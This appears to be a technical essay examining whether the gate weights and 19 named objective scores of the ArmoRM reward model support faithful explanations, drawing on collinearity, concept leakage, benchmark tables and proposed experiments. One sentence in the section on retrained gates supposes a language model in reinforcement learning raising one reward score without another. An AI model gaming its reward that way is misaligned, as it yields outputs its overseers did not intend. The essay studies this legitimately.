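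Suppose honesty and truthfulness correlate at 0.94, and a third objective, safety, has the same typical gap but is uncorrelated with either. Moving a weight of 0.3 from honesty to truthfulness changes the final gap by 0.10, while moving it from honesty to safety changes the gap by 0.42. The data therefore barely constrain how weight is divided between honesty and truthfulness, but they constrain the combined weight of the two much more tightly, so claims about the combined weight are more reliable.

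ArmoRM probably has pairs like this, because its developers deliberately kept similar objectives from different datasets. A developer could calculate $S$ from saved scores. The calculation should use the corrected scores, since removing the effect of verbosity may also remove some of the correlation between objectives, and should cover one kind of prompt at a time, because gaps that move together on recipe requests may not move together on requests for weapons.

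### Collinearity and equally accurate models

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. In an ordinary regression with two inputs that correlate at $\rho$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. When $\rho$ is 0.94, this factor is 8.6, so the standard error is almost three times as large. The regression can still predict well, but a new sample may give quite different coefficients. Gate weights are never negative and sum to one, so they can't become large with opposite signs as regression coefficients can. However, weight can still shift freely between two similar objectives.

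The problem also occurs outside linear regression. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described how many different models can fit the same data about equally well while implying different conclusions about which inputs matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) proposes reporting a range for each input's importance. The range runs from the lowest to the highest importance that the input has in any model of a given type whose loss is within a set tolerance of a reference model's. For ArmoRM, a developer could report the range of weights that nearly equally accurate gates give to honesty on medical questions. A range from 0.35 to 0.45 would support the claim that honesty is a priority there, but a range from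 0 to 0.6 would not, even if the released model's weight were 0.4.

### Fixed weights against a gate

If one fixed set of weights predicted preferences as well as the gate, there would be little reason to interpret how the gate's weights change from prompt to prompt. ArmoRM's lead over its original backbone model on RewardBench doesn't show whether fixed weights would do as well, because the lead could come from either the gate or the 19 objective scores.

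The EMNLP 2024 version of ArmoRM's paper includes a test that separates the two. Wang, Xiong and colleagues learned a single set of weights for the same 19 corrected scores, in the same training setup, and used it for every prompt. This model scored 84.9, compared with 83.6 for the original model and 89.0 for ArmoRM with its gate. Of the 5.4-point improvement over the original model, 1.3 points came with the objective scores and fixed weights, and the other 4.1 from letting the weights depend on the prompt.

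The table compares these models with others that use fixed weights or a gate. Its last column is an unweighted average of the four categories shown. The overall scores above also include a fifth category at half weight.

| Model | Weights | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's original backbone model | None; one score | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
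| ArmoRM | Fixed, learned | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 86.1 |
| ArmoRM | Gate | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| QRM | Gate | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| URM, second version | Fixed | 96.9 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2, 70 billion parameters | Fixed | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| HelpSteer2, 340 billion parameters | Fixed | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

The gate's biggest advantage is on Chat Hard, where it scores 14.5 points higher than fixed weights. The two versions of ArmoRM must therefore prefer different responses in at least one in seven of those pairs, so the weights matter there. On ordinary chat the gate scores 2.5 points lower. These results fit Wang, Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-dependent weights are particularly useful for complex and nuanced cases.

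This is good evidence against the most sceptical view, that ArmoRM's gate contributes nothing, but it doesn't show that the gate found the only good weights. Fixed weights give the model 18 numbers to adjust, while the gate has millions of parameters, and a differently trained gate could have the same advantage.

URM scores nearly as well as ArmoRM using fixed weights instead of a gate. Its second version starts from the same backbone as ArmoRM and combines only five scores, yet it averages 89.9. That is half a point below the 90.4 that Lou and colleagues list for ArmoRM in their own table, where ArmoRM's safety score is slightly lower than elsewhere. On Chat Hard, URM scores slightly higher than ArmoRM with its gate.

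Lou and colleagues trained URM's backbone further on the HelpSteer2 dataset, whereas ArmoRM's stayed frozen. A gate may be especially useful when the scores are crude, because it can combine them differently for each kind of prompt. With better scores, one combination for all prompts may be nearly enough. The URM comparison can't prove this, since the training data and objectives also changed.

None of URM's five objectives is about safety, but the model still gets 88.2% of the Safety pairs right. A reward model can therefore do reasonably well on dangerous prompts without putting a large weight on a safety objective. ArmoRM does better on these pairs, and its weight on safety may be part of the reason.

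The HelpSteer2 models, which Dorka gives as examples of fixed weighting, provide similar evidence. The larger one has the highest average in the table, but it also has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM, so its result mainly shows that a reward model with fixed weights can be accurate.

### The closest thing to a retrained gate

QRM is the closest to a second training of ArmoRM's gate, because Dorka kept the same objectives, frozen backbone and ten sources of preference data. QRM's average score is 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM's. This is close to a tie, since Lou and colleagues give margins of 0.1 to 0.4 points for the scores in their ablation tests.

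Dorka compares the models' accuracy but not their weights. Both models are public, so anyone could run them on the same prompts and compare the 19 weights each produces. Close agreement would be persuasive because the two gates were trained with different settings. Disagreement would be harder to interpret because QRM's gate combines ranges of scores, for which different weights may work best.

### New weights for ArmoRM's scores

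Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, come closer to holding the scores constant. They wanted a reward model that could judge explanations of why a social media post is offensive. Four language models each wrote three explanations per post. For the first, the model was given only the post. For the second, it was also given whether people had labelled the post offensive, and for the third, the group and the stereotype involved as well.

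Vecchi and colleagues counted better-informed explanations as better, except that for inoffensive posts they treated the second and third as equal. This ordering only roughly matches human judgement. In their validation study, annotators ranked the third explanation above the first 61% of the time. The researchers then trained several small models to combine ArmoRM's 19 scores for each explanation.

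| How the 19 scores are combined | Learned parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's own gate, unchanged | None | 52.4% |
| One fixed weight per objective | 21 | 74.9% |
| Small neural network | 71,170 | 79.5% |
| Two experts, trained on preferences only | 841 | 80.3% |
| Two experts, also trained to recognise offensive posts | 841 | 80.4% |

The choice of weights matters. ArmoRM's gate had no training on this task, and fitting one fixed weight per objective improved accuracy by more than 22 points. Letting the combination vary added about five more points. However, the varying models are not gates in ArmoRM's sense, because their weights depend on the scores of the explanation itself, so two responses to one post can receive different weights, and because their experts can use negative weights.

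In the models in the last two rows, each expert rescales the 19 scores and adds them up in its own way, and a softmax sets each expert's weight. The two models differ only in whether training also pushed these weights to follow people's ratings of how offensive the post was. Their accuracies are almost identical, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

The two models' mixing weights are less alike. On the best-informed explanations, the weights correlate with offensiveness at 0.82 in the model trained to recognise it and 0.73 in the other. On the least-informed explanations, the correlations are 0.59 and 0.48. Vecchi and colleagues reasonably take these correlations as a sign that both models learned to divide the work by whether a post is offensive.

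If two quantities correlate with a third at 0.82 and 0.73, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.99, so these correlations don't show how closely the two sets of weights agree. The models may use almost the same mix for every explanation or share only a general tendency.

Vecchi and colleagues also tried many settings for the training loss. The ten best models had accuracies between 80.2% and 80.6%, but the researchers show the objective weights of only the best one. From these weights they conclude that its preferences depend more on coherence and complexity than on superficial fluency. That may be true of that model, but they would need to check whether the other nine have similar weights before extending the claim to what makes a good explanation of hate speech.

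In ten-fold cross-validation, they trained ten copies of each model, each on a slightly different nine-tenths of the data. This gave them most of what they needed to check whether other weightings would score equally well, but they compared only the copies' accuracy, not their weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues likewise report accuracy for one trained gate, without comparing its weights with those of a second gate trained from a new random seed.

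### What a tie would mean

Suppose someone retrains ArmoRM's gate and gets the same accuracy with different weights. On medical questions, the original gate gives honesty a weight of 0.4 and truthfulness 0.1, and the retrained gate swaps them.

A sceptic would call the weights arbitrary, because the preference data did not favour honesty over truthfulness and the first gate's emphasis on honesty came from its random seed. A developer who reported that honesty matters most for medical questions would have reported the opposite after retraining with a different seed.

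A defender of gating explanations would answer, as defenders of attention weights do, that each description is true of its own model. If a response gained on honesty but not on truthfulness, the first model would reward it more than the second would. The two models agree on the test data only because such responses are rare there.

The defender and the sceptic are both right, but about different claims. The defender's answer is enough for someone debugging a particular model, who needs to know how it will score unusual responses. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a language model may find ways to raise one score without the other. The sceptic's answer applies to anyone who uses the weights to learn what people value or what the preference data favour, because neither changed between the two training runs.

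Reporting contributions instead of weights leaves the same problem. If A leads B by 0.2 on both honesty and truthfulness, the first gate assigns 0.08 to honesty and 0.02 to truthfulness, and the second swaps the two values. Both gates assign 0.10 to the pair. When two objectives usually move together, it is safer to report their combined contribution.

### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test on ArmoRM would freeze the backbone, the 19 objective scores and the verbosity correction, and change only the gate. The researchers would need several kinds of gate:

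- Ten gates with the original architecture, data and settings, each trained from a different random seed.
- A uniform gate, which gives every objective a weight of 1/19, and the learned fixed weights from the EMNLP paper.
- A gate whose 19 weights are shuffled among the objectives for each prompt.
- A gate that gives each prompt the weights meant for another, randomly chosen prompt.

Shuffling weights between objectives breaks the link between each weight and its named objective. Shuffling them between prompts keeps each objective's average weight but breaks the link to the prompt. If shuffling between prompts barely reduced accuracy on some type of prompt, there would be little reason to think that the gate's weights for that type explain the reward model's preferences.

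*ENCORE* (2025), which develops a way to weight safety rules in a reward model, adds random non-negative weights that sum to one as another useful baseline. It averages the results of three draws. With ArmoRM's saved scores, researchers could test thousands of draws, enough to estimate what share of all fixed weightings comes within, say, half a point of the best one.

The researchers should first compare accuracy on new pairs, separately for each category, since the published results suggest that the weights matter more on Chat Hard than elsewhere. Retrained gates may not be equally good. Vecchi and colleagues report that the accuracy of their neural network with 256 hidden units ranged from 59% to 81% across training runs. Disagreement between a good gate and a bad one wouldn't show that equally accurate weightings exist, so the researchers should then compare only gates with similar accuracy.

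For each prompt, they could then calculate how much weight would have to move to turn one gate's weights into another's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A distance of 0.3 between two gates would be reassuring if a single gate's weights typically differed by 0.8 between two unrelated prompts, but worrying if they differed by only 0.3, because changing the seed would then matter as much as changing the prompt.

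Two gates could correlate strongly just because both give code-complexity a large weight on every prompt. Subtracting each objective's average weight first would show whether the gates' weights also vary similarly from prompt to prompt, and this variation is what a gate is supposed to add.

Finally, the researchers would compare contributions by checking, for each pair of responses, whether the same objective contributes most under every gate. They would then repeat the check after combining objectives whose scores usually rise and fall together. If the gates agree only after objectives are combined, developers should report the combined groups. If the gates still disagree but lead to the same preferred responses, an explanation based on one gate applies only to that gate.

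Agreement between all ten retrained gates would be strong evidence that the weights are reproducible, but other weights might still work, because the same training method may always find the same solution out of many. To look for other solutions, researchers could train an adversary, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, and increase its reward for using different weights until accuracy starts to fall. The difference between its weights and the original ones just before that point would be a lower bound on how far the weights can change without affecting accuracy.

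## Whether the named objectives are separate measurements

Analyses of contributions and of alternative weightings both take the 19 objective scores as given. But a weight on honesty can explain something about honesty only if the honesty score measures honesty rather than overall response quality. ArmoRM's design gives some reason to doubt this, because all 19 scores are linear functions of the same features, which come from a model that Dong and colleagues had already trained to predict overall preference.

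### One direction for each prompt

For a given prompt, ArmoRM compares responses along a single direction in the backbone's 4,096-dimensional feature space, the output vector $v(x)$. This vector is a weighted average of the linear layer's 19 columns, $w_i$, each corrected for verbosity. A list of contributions splits one number into 19 parts, and the name on each part is accurate only to the extent that its column measures the named objective.

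The backbone originally had one output, which read overall quality along a single direction. Call that direction $q$, scaled to length 1. Any column of the linear layer splits into a part along $q$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$w_i=a_i\,q+u_i,\qquad r_i=a_i\,q^{\top}f+u_i^{\top}f$$

The first term of $r_i$ is general quality and the second is whatever else the objective adds. Leaving out the verbosity correction, the final score is

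$$R=\Big(\sum_i g_i a_i\Big)\,q^{\top}f+\sum_i g_i\,u_i^{\top}f$$

Judges tend to rate a good response highly on most objectives, so $a_i$ is probably positive for most of them. The gate can then make general quality count for more by moving weight to the objective with the largest $a_i$, regardless of what that objective is called. Suppose one unit of general quality raises the instruction-following and truthfulness scores by 0.2 each and the code-complexity score by 0.5. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order, the unit adds 0.23 to the final score. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it adds 0.44.

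Training could well favour such a shift. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the preferred response's lead grows, and the scaling factor β is the same for every prompt. On prompts where general quality nearly always predicts the preferred response, the gate can lower the loss by putting more weight on objectives with bigger score gaps between the two responses. A large weight might then reflect how predictable people's choices are on that kind of prompt, and have little to do with the named quality.

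A developer could calculate all 19 values of $a_i$ from the public weights of ArmoRM and of the reward model that supplied its backbone.

### A coding objective for a question about English

In the example on ArmoRM's model card, a request for synonyms of "beautiful", code-complexity has a coefficient of 0.199, nearly four times the 0.053 that each of the 19 objectives would get in an even split. The next-largest positive coefficient, for ultrafeedback-instruction-following, is only 0.079. The other 17 gate weights, including the one for verbosity, add up to about 0.72, so most of the weight is on objectives that the card doesn't list.

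Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the backbone and skipped missing ratings, so the 19 columns are 19 separate regressions. They fitted the code-complexity column only to ratings from CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset about coding. No rater scored anything like a list of synonyms for code complexity, but the regression still produces a score for such a list, and the gate can use that score if it helps predict preferences.

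Several things could have put a coding objective first, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible reason | What a developer would find |
|---|---|
| Outside coding, the score carries general quality or correctness | The score rises when someone corrects mistakes in a list of synonyms |
| The score varies very little on ordinary English | Its contributions are small despite the large weight |
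| The gate gives code-complexity a large weight on almost every prompt | Its average weight over many unrelated prompts is also near 0.2 |
| The prompt's features happen to resemble those of coding prompts | Coding prompts get similar weights, and a paraphrase of this prompt may not |
| One training run happened to settle there | A gate trained from another random seed puts the weight elsewhere |

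More than one of these explanations could be true. The general-quality explanation has a small difficulty. None of the four objectives that name no particular quality (ultrafeedback-overall-score, prometheus-score, argilla-overall-quality and argilla-judge-lm) has a coefficient above 0.079 here, although they seem the most likely to carry a general signal. Either the coefficients reflect something else, or the names are a poor guide to which score best captures general quality.

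This is one example, which the card describes as a random sample from HelpSteer's validation set. Probably nobody picked it for being strange, but one odd result from one random draw is compatible with odd results on as few as 5% of prompts. Running the gate on a few thousand prompts would show how common they are.

The card also contains code for scoring three answers to the same question: the bare list, a numbered list of fifteen synonyms with a sentence before and after it, and "Sorry i cannot answer this." All three get the same gate weights. Printing the 19 objective scores beside each final score would show whether code-complexity accounts for much of the difference between either list's score and the refusal's.

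### Concept leakage

Researchers met a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which are mostly image classifiers. These models score an input on named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, then use those scores to predict a label, such as the species. In ArmoRM, the objectives correspond to the concepts and the preference to the label. Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information beyond the concept.

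Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits. Their concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data. The correct label for both concepts was then always no, so the labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They trained a network to score the two concepts, froze its weights, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two scores alone. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

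The scores were useful because they were continuous rather than yes-or-no. A score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also varies among sevens and twos. In this dataset, it correlated at −0.72 with the main axis along which the images differ, and that axis alone predicts odd or even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes leakage as a projection of the data onto the few dimensions defined by the concept weights, which preserves some of the data's structure. ArmoRM's linear layer is a projection of this kind, from 4,096 dimensions to 19.

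Scoring a list of synonyms for code complexity is much like scoring a picture of a seven on whether it is a four. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries. These leaked too, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

Training the concept scores before the final predictor, as ArmoRM does, therefore doesn't prevent leakage. ArmoRM may be more prone to leakage than the concept network in the digits experiment. That network had no training on odd and even, whereas ArmoRM's backbone had already learned to predict preferences, which the gate is later trained on.

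Training the concepts and the label together can make explanations seriously misleading. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made the label depend on three independent yes-or-no facts but supplied concept labels for only two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true answers to the two facts reached 0.875, but the concept model reached 0.999 because its two scores also contained information about the third fact. In the final predictor, one concept appeared more important than it was in the rule that generated the labels. ArmoRM's frozen linear layer avoids this joint training, so the digits experiment is the closer comparison.

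Removing correlations does not guarantee separate measurements either, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still be closely related. For example, a score that depends only on length, but is highest for medium-length responses and equally low for short and long ones, can have zero correlation with length. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that makes concept representations uncorrelated and found that they could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to others. ArmoRM's verbosity correction only sets a correlation to zero, so the corrected scores may still carry information about verbosity.

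### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. A model can't identify reptiles from concepts that omit scales unless information about scales gets in some other way. The same must be true of preferences, since 19 objectives that leave out humour, for instance, can hardly cover every reason for liking one response more than another.

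The argument starts from two definitions. Write $C_i$ for the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for the model's representation of it, $Y$ for the final label and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage between concepts, and leakage about the task, are then

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In ArmoRM's case, the first inequality would hold if the honesty score revealed more than the honesty ratings do about truthfulness ratings. The second would hold if that score revealed more than those honesty ratings do about which response people prefer.

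GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses on both honesty and truthfulness, so a developer could test the first inequality with existing data. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because GPT-4's ratings are whole numbers with some noise, and a regression averages much of that noise away. The predicted score could therefore be more informative than GPT-4's rating even if it measured only honesty.

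Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when an expert corrects its concept scores. A similar test could be run on ArmoRM by replacing its predicted scores with real ratings, one objective at a time, and checking whether it agrees with people more often. If agreement falls, the gate was relying on information in the predicted score that the rating doesn't contain. The preferences used to measure agreement would have to be collected separately from the ratings, because developers often make UltraFeedback's preference pairs from the ratings themselves, which would make success almost automatic. The real ratings would also need the same spread as the predicted scores.

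This defence is convincing on accuracy and control. It gives less support to explaining a preference by naming an objective. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a model with an incomplete list of concepts, and argues that this would be just as true without leakage. But if the code-complexity score helps ArmoRM rank lists of synonyms, "code complexity" is the wrong explanation for the ranking, even though the leakage is useful.

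### What reward-lens measured

Nadaf's library, *reward-lens*, provides some of the few published measurements from inside ArmoRM. Nadaf compared directions in feature space for four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In ArmoRM the cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, or angles of about 70 to 17 degrees. In Skywork-Reward, which has a single output, they ranged from 0.534 to 0.917.

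ArmoRM's qualities therefore overlap, some of them almost completely, but at least one pair is further apart than any pair in the ordinary model. These cosines are not between ArmoRM's 19 columns, because the comparison includes Skywork-Reward, which has no such columns. The library can estimate a quality's direction by averaging the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses. If Nadaf used that method here, some overlap is inevitable, because every direction would include whatever makes a response preferred in general. The library can also compare the 19 columns directly, which would be more relevant.

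Even then, a cosine between columns would not show how closely two scores move together, because that depends on how the features vary across real responses. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1. One score adds them, and the other subtracts the second from the first. The two directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but the scores have a correlation of 0.8.

Something similar may be happening with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most objective scores correlate highly with it, yet Nadaf's verbosity direction has a cosine of −0.052 with the average of the 19 columns. Both findings can be right, although the small number of examples behind Nadaf's direction may also contribute to the discrepancy. The correlation between score gaps on real pairs is the better measure for explaining preferences, and it also determines how freely weight can move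 between objectives.

Nadaf also looked at which parts of the backbone contribute most to the score. On Skywork-Reward, any two of the four qualities share nine or ten of their top ten components. On ArmoRM, they share six to eight. ArmoRM's preferences also form earlier in the network, and at depths that vary more between pairs. Nadaf attributes this earlier, more variable formation to ArmoRM's multi-objective design and its gate. But these calculations use the plain average of the 19 columns for every prompt, so the gate can't have caused the differences. Running the same analysis on the backbone with its original single output would show whether the named objectives contributed to them.

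Nadaf's swapping experiment used the same average and only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. The rank correlations were −0.282 for helpfulness, 0.125 for correctness and 0.075 for safety, with a mean of −0.027. For correctness, the Pearson correlation on the same data was 0.42, so the choice of statistic also matters. The experiment didn't test the gate, and it can't show whether the 19 scores are separate.

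### How the ratings constrain the scores

Correlated scores are not necessarily a defect, since different quantities can be correlated, as height and weight are. A factually correct response is usually also more helpful, so accurate measures of correctness and helpfulness should correlate.

The way Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted the linear layer gives this defence some mathematical support. Write $s_i$ for the ratings on objective $i$. For two objectives rated on the same responses, such as UltraFeedback's honesty and truthfulness, ordinary least squares gives

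$$w_{\text{hon}}-w_{\text{tru}}=\mathbb{E}\big[ff^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(s_{\text{hon}}-s_{\text{tru}})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the result of a regression whose target is the difference between the two ratings. When ArmoRM scores a response higher on honesty than on truthfulness, the difference between its scores is therefore the best linear prediction of the difference between the ratings GPT-4 would give. General quality that raises both ratings equally cancels in the subtraction.

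To check whether honesty and truthfulness scores are separate measurements, a developer should report how well the difference between the two scores predicts the difference between the two ratings on new responses. This is a stricter check than comparing honesty scores with honesty ratings. Good responses get high honesty ratings, so a score that measured only general quality would pass that comparison, but it would fail to predict which responses are rated higher for honesty than for truthfulness. If the prediction is poor, the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

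The model card's five predictions for the list of synonyms can't show whether the named objectives are separate measurements, even though they are close to the human ratings. Raters may score most responses higher on coherence than on complexity, in which case a model that always predicted each attribute's average might do about as well.

The equation also does not help with objectives from different datasets. Code-complexity and helpsteer-coherence come from different responses and different judges, so the fitting does not control how their scores differ on a list of synonyms.

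Benchmark results rule out the extreme case in which all 19 corrected scores are positive multiples of a single quality score. In that case, changing the non-negative weights could not change which response wins. The gated and fixed-weight versions of ArmoRM rank at least one in seven Chat Hard pairs differently, so the scores must contain more than one signal. Those signals could still differ from the ones the objectives are named after.

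Comparing correlations among the predicted scores with correlations among the ratings would also help, but noise in the ratings can make the comparison misleading. If the real correlation between honesty and truthfulness is 0.9, and a fifth of the variance in each set of ratings is noise, the ratings will have a correlation of only 0.72. Predicted scores with a correlation of 0.9 would then make it look as if the model had treated the two qualities as more alike than they are, when it had only removed the noise.

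### Training on preferences and ratings together

ArmoRM's backbone was trained on preferences first, and the objectives were added afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train their model, SMORM, for both at once. It has one backbone with two linear outputs. One output is a single score trained on preference pairs, and the other is a set of attribute scores trained on ratings. Both losses update the backbone.

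The table compares the average of the attribute scores when the model learns from ratings alone and when it also learns from preferences. Figures are percentages correct on RewardBench.

| Base model and ratings | Safety, ratings alone | Safety, joint | Chat Hard, ratings alone | Chat Hard, joint | Average, ratings alone | Average, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 46.1 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
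| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 57.4 | 75.8 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 68.6 | 86.4 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 54.3 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Zhang and colleagues present the gains as a benefit, and they do improve accuracy. But the safety columns are worrying for anyone who wants to take the names of the attribute scores literally. Neither set of ratings has a safety attribute, yet in the last row, accuracy on safety pairs rose by 29 points when the backbone also learned from preferences. Scores named after qualities such as helpfulness and coherence apparently came to reflect safety too. A charitable reading is that refusing a dangerous request is part of being helpful, and that joint training taught the model to recognise this. Even so, a developer who saw a high helpfulness score on a refusal wouldn't know whether it reflected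 helpfulness as the raters understood it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem linking the two outputs. If $r_s$ is the single score and $r_m$ the average attribute score, then

$$r_m(x,y)\ge c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that are not negative, assuming that the attribute ratings and the single score are positively related overall. They conclude that a high single score guarantees a respectable average across the attributes. The guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is small. The theorem also assumes that the features are bounded, which keeps both scores within a fixed range, and some large enough $\varepsilon$ then satisfies the inequality whatever the model has learned. It also concerns only the average, so it would hold equally well for attribute scores that were all copies of one another.

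An eight-billion-parameter version of SMORM, with a gate like ArmoRM's, averages 90.4 on RewardBench, the same score Zhang and colleagues list for ArmoRM. SMORM learned its attributes from 20,000 rated examples and ArmoRM from about 585,000. Detailed ratings may therefore contribute less to accuracy than the number of named objectives suggests, and much of both models' accuracy may come from preference data.

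### Features that get their names afterwards

Another option is to give up on named objectives and look for separate features inside the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, which introduces the reward model SARM, objects that a score such as helpfulness is opaque because nobody can see what produced it. SARM's autoencoder, trained on about a billion tokens of web text, has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, and it sets all but the most active ones to zero. Unlike ArmoRM's gate weights, the weights on these features are the same for every prompt and can be negative.

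SARM's zero activations are an advantage over ArmoRM. A SARM feature for programming that is inactive on a list of synonyms contributes nothing to the list's reward. ArmoRM computes a code-complexity score even for that list, and its gate can always give that score weight.

SARM's developers also multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for everything else, including the rejected responses to the same prompts, barely changed. This is better evidence of a separate measurement than anything published for ArmoRM's objectives, although it concerns only one feature.

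The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o wrote them after looking at passages that activate each feature. It describes one feature as "ethical considerations", but the first example is a standard closing line inviting further questions. Such lines may be common in polite, well-finished answers, in which case the feature also reflects some general quality. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", activates on a mild joke about three men in a bar.

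SARM's training also allows leakage. Its developers froze the autoencoder during preference training but kept training the layers below it, so those layers can learn to activate a feature whenever doing so improves the reward. This kind of joint training caused the worst leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, SARM scores 73.6 and ArmoRM 66.5. When SARM's developers replaced its pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, it still scored 68.4. The pretrained features improve accuracy, but a model can do well without them, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's features or objectives match their labels.

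### Editing one quality at a time

The most direct test of whether each score measures the quality it is named for is to change one quality in a response, keep the others fixed, and record what happens to all 19 scores. Such edits can separate qualities that usually occur together, which correlations across ordinary responses can't do.

Honesty and truthfulness are a good pair to test first. In UltraFeedback, honesty includes expressing uncertainty where knowledge is lacking. Suppose a response confidently states a wrong date. Adding a suitable note of doubt should raise the honesty score and leave the truthfulness score almost unchanged, since the date is still wrong. Correcting the date while keeping the confident tone should mainly raise truthfulness. If both edits raise both scores by the same amount, ArmoRM doesn't distinguish between the two qualities.

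The list of synonyms can be used to test what the coding objective measures. It includes two adverbs, "Nicely" and "Beautifully", and repeats "Stunning". An editor could replace the adverbs and the duplicate with suitable adjectives, keeping the length and layout the same. If the code-complexity score rises, it is measuring something like correctness on this prompt, which would help explain the large coefficient. If the score doesn't change, that explanation becomes less likely.

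*reward-lens* already includes probes of this type for length, confidence, formatting, flattery and repetition, but each has only one to three pairs, too few to establish much. For example, the effect of flattery on ArmoRM was −11.92 standard deviations, but this figure comes from two pairs and is so large mainly because their results happened to be close together. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each quality. That comes to 450 pairs for the 15 ArmoRM objectives that name a particular quality, which is a manageable number for a language model to draft and people to check.

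A careless edit changes several qualities at once, so raters should score both versions on every quality without knowing which is the original, and the developer should keep a pair only if it differs on the intended quality alone. Some objectives may be impossible to separate this way. For example, it is hard to imagine making a response follow instructions better without also making it more helpful. In such cases, the two names probably shouldn't count as separate explanations.

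The results would form a table whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the average change in objective score $j$ when editors improve quality $i$. If the objectives are separate measurements, the large entries will be where the edited quality and the score share a name. If they all measure general quality, every column will look much the same. Blocks of large entries would show which objectives measure something in common.

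A developer could combine this table with the effective coefficients for a given prompt:

$$e_i(x)=\sum_j c_j(x)\,M_{ij}$$

This is the expected change in the final score from improving quality $i$, summed over every objective whose score changes. Suppose the coefficients are 0.1 for honesty and 0.4 for truthfulness, and that making a response more honest raises the two scores by 0.05 and 0.04. The final score rises by 0.005 through the honesty score and by 0.016 through the truthfulness score. ArmoRM's total reward for the added honesty would then be 0.021, about four times the amount from the honesty score alone.
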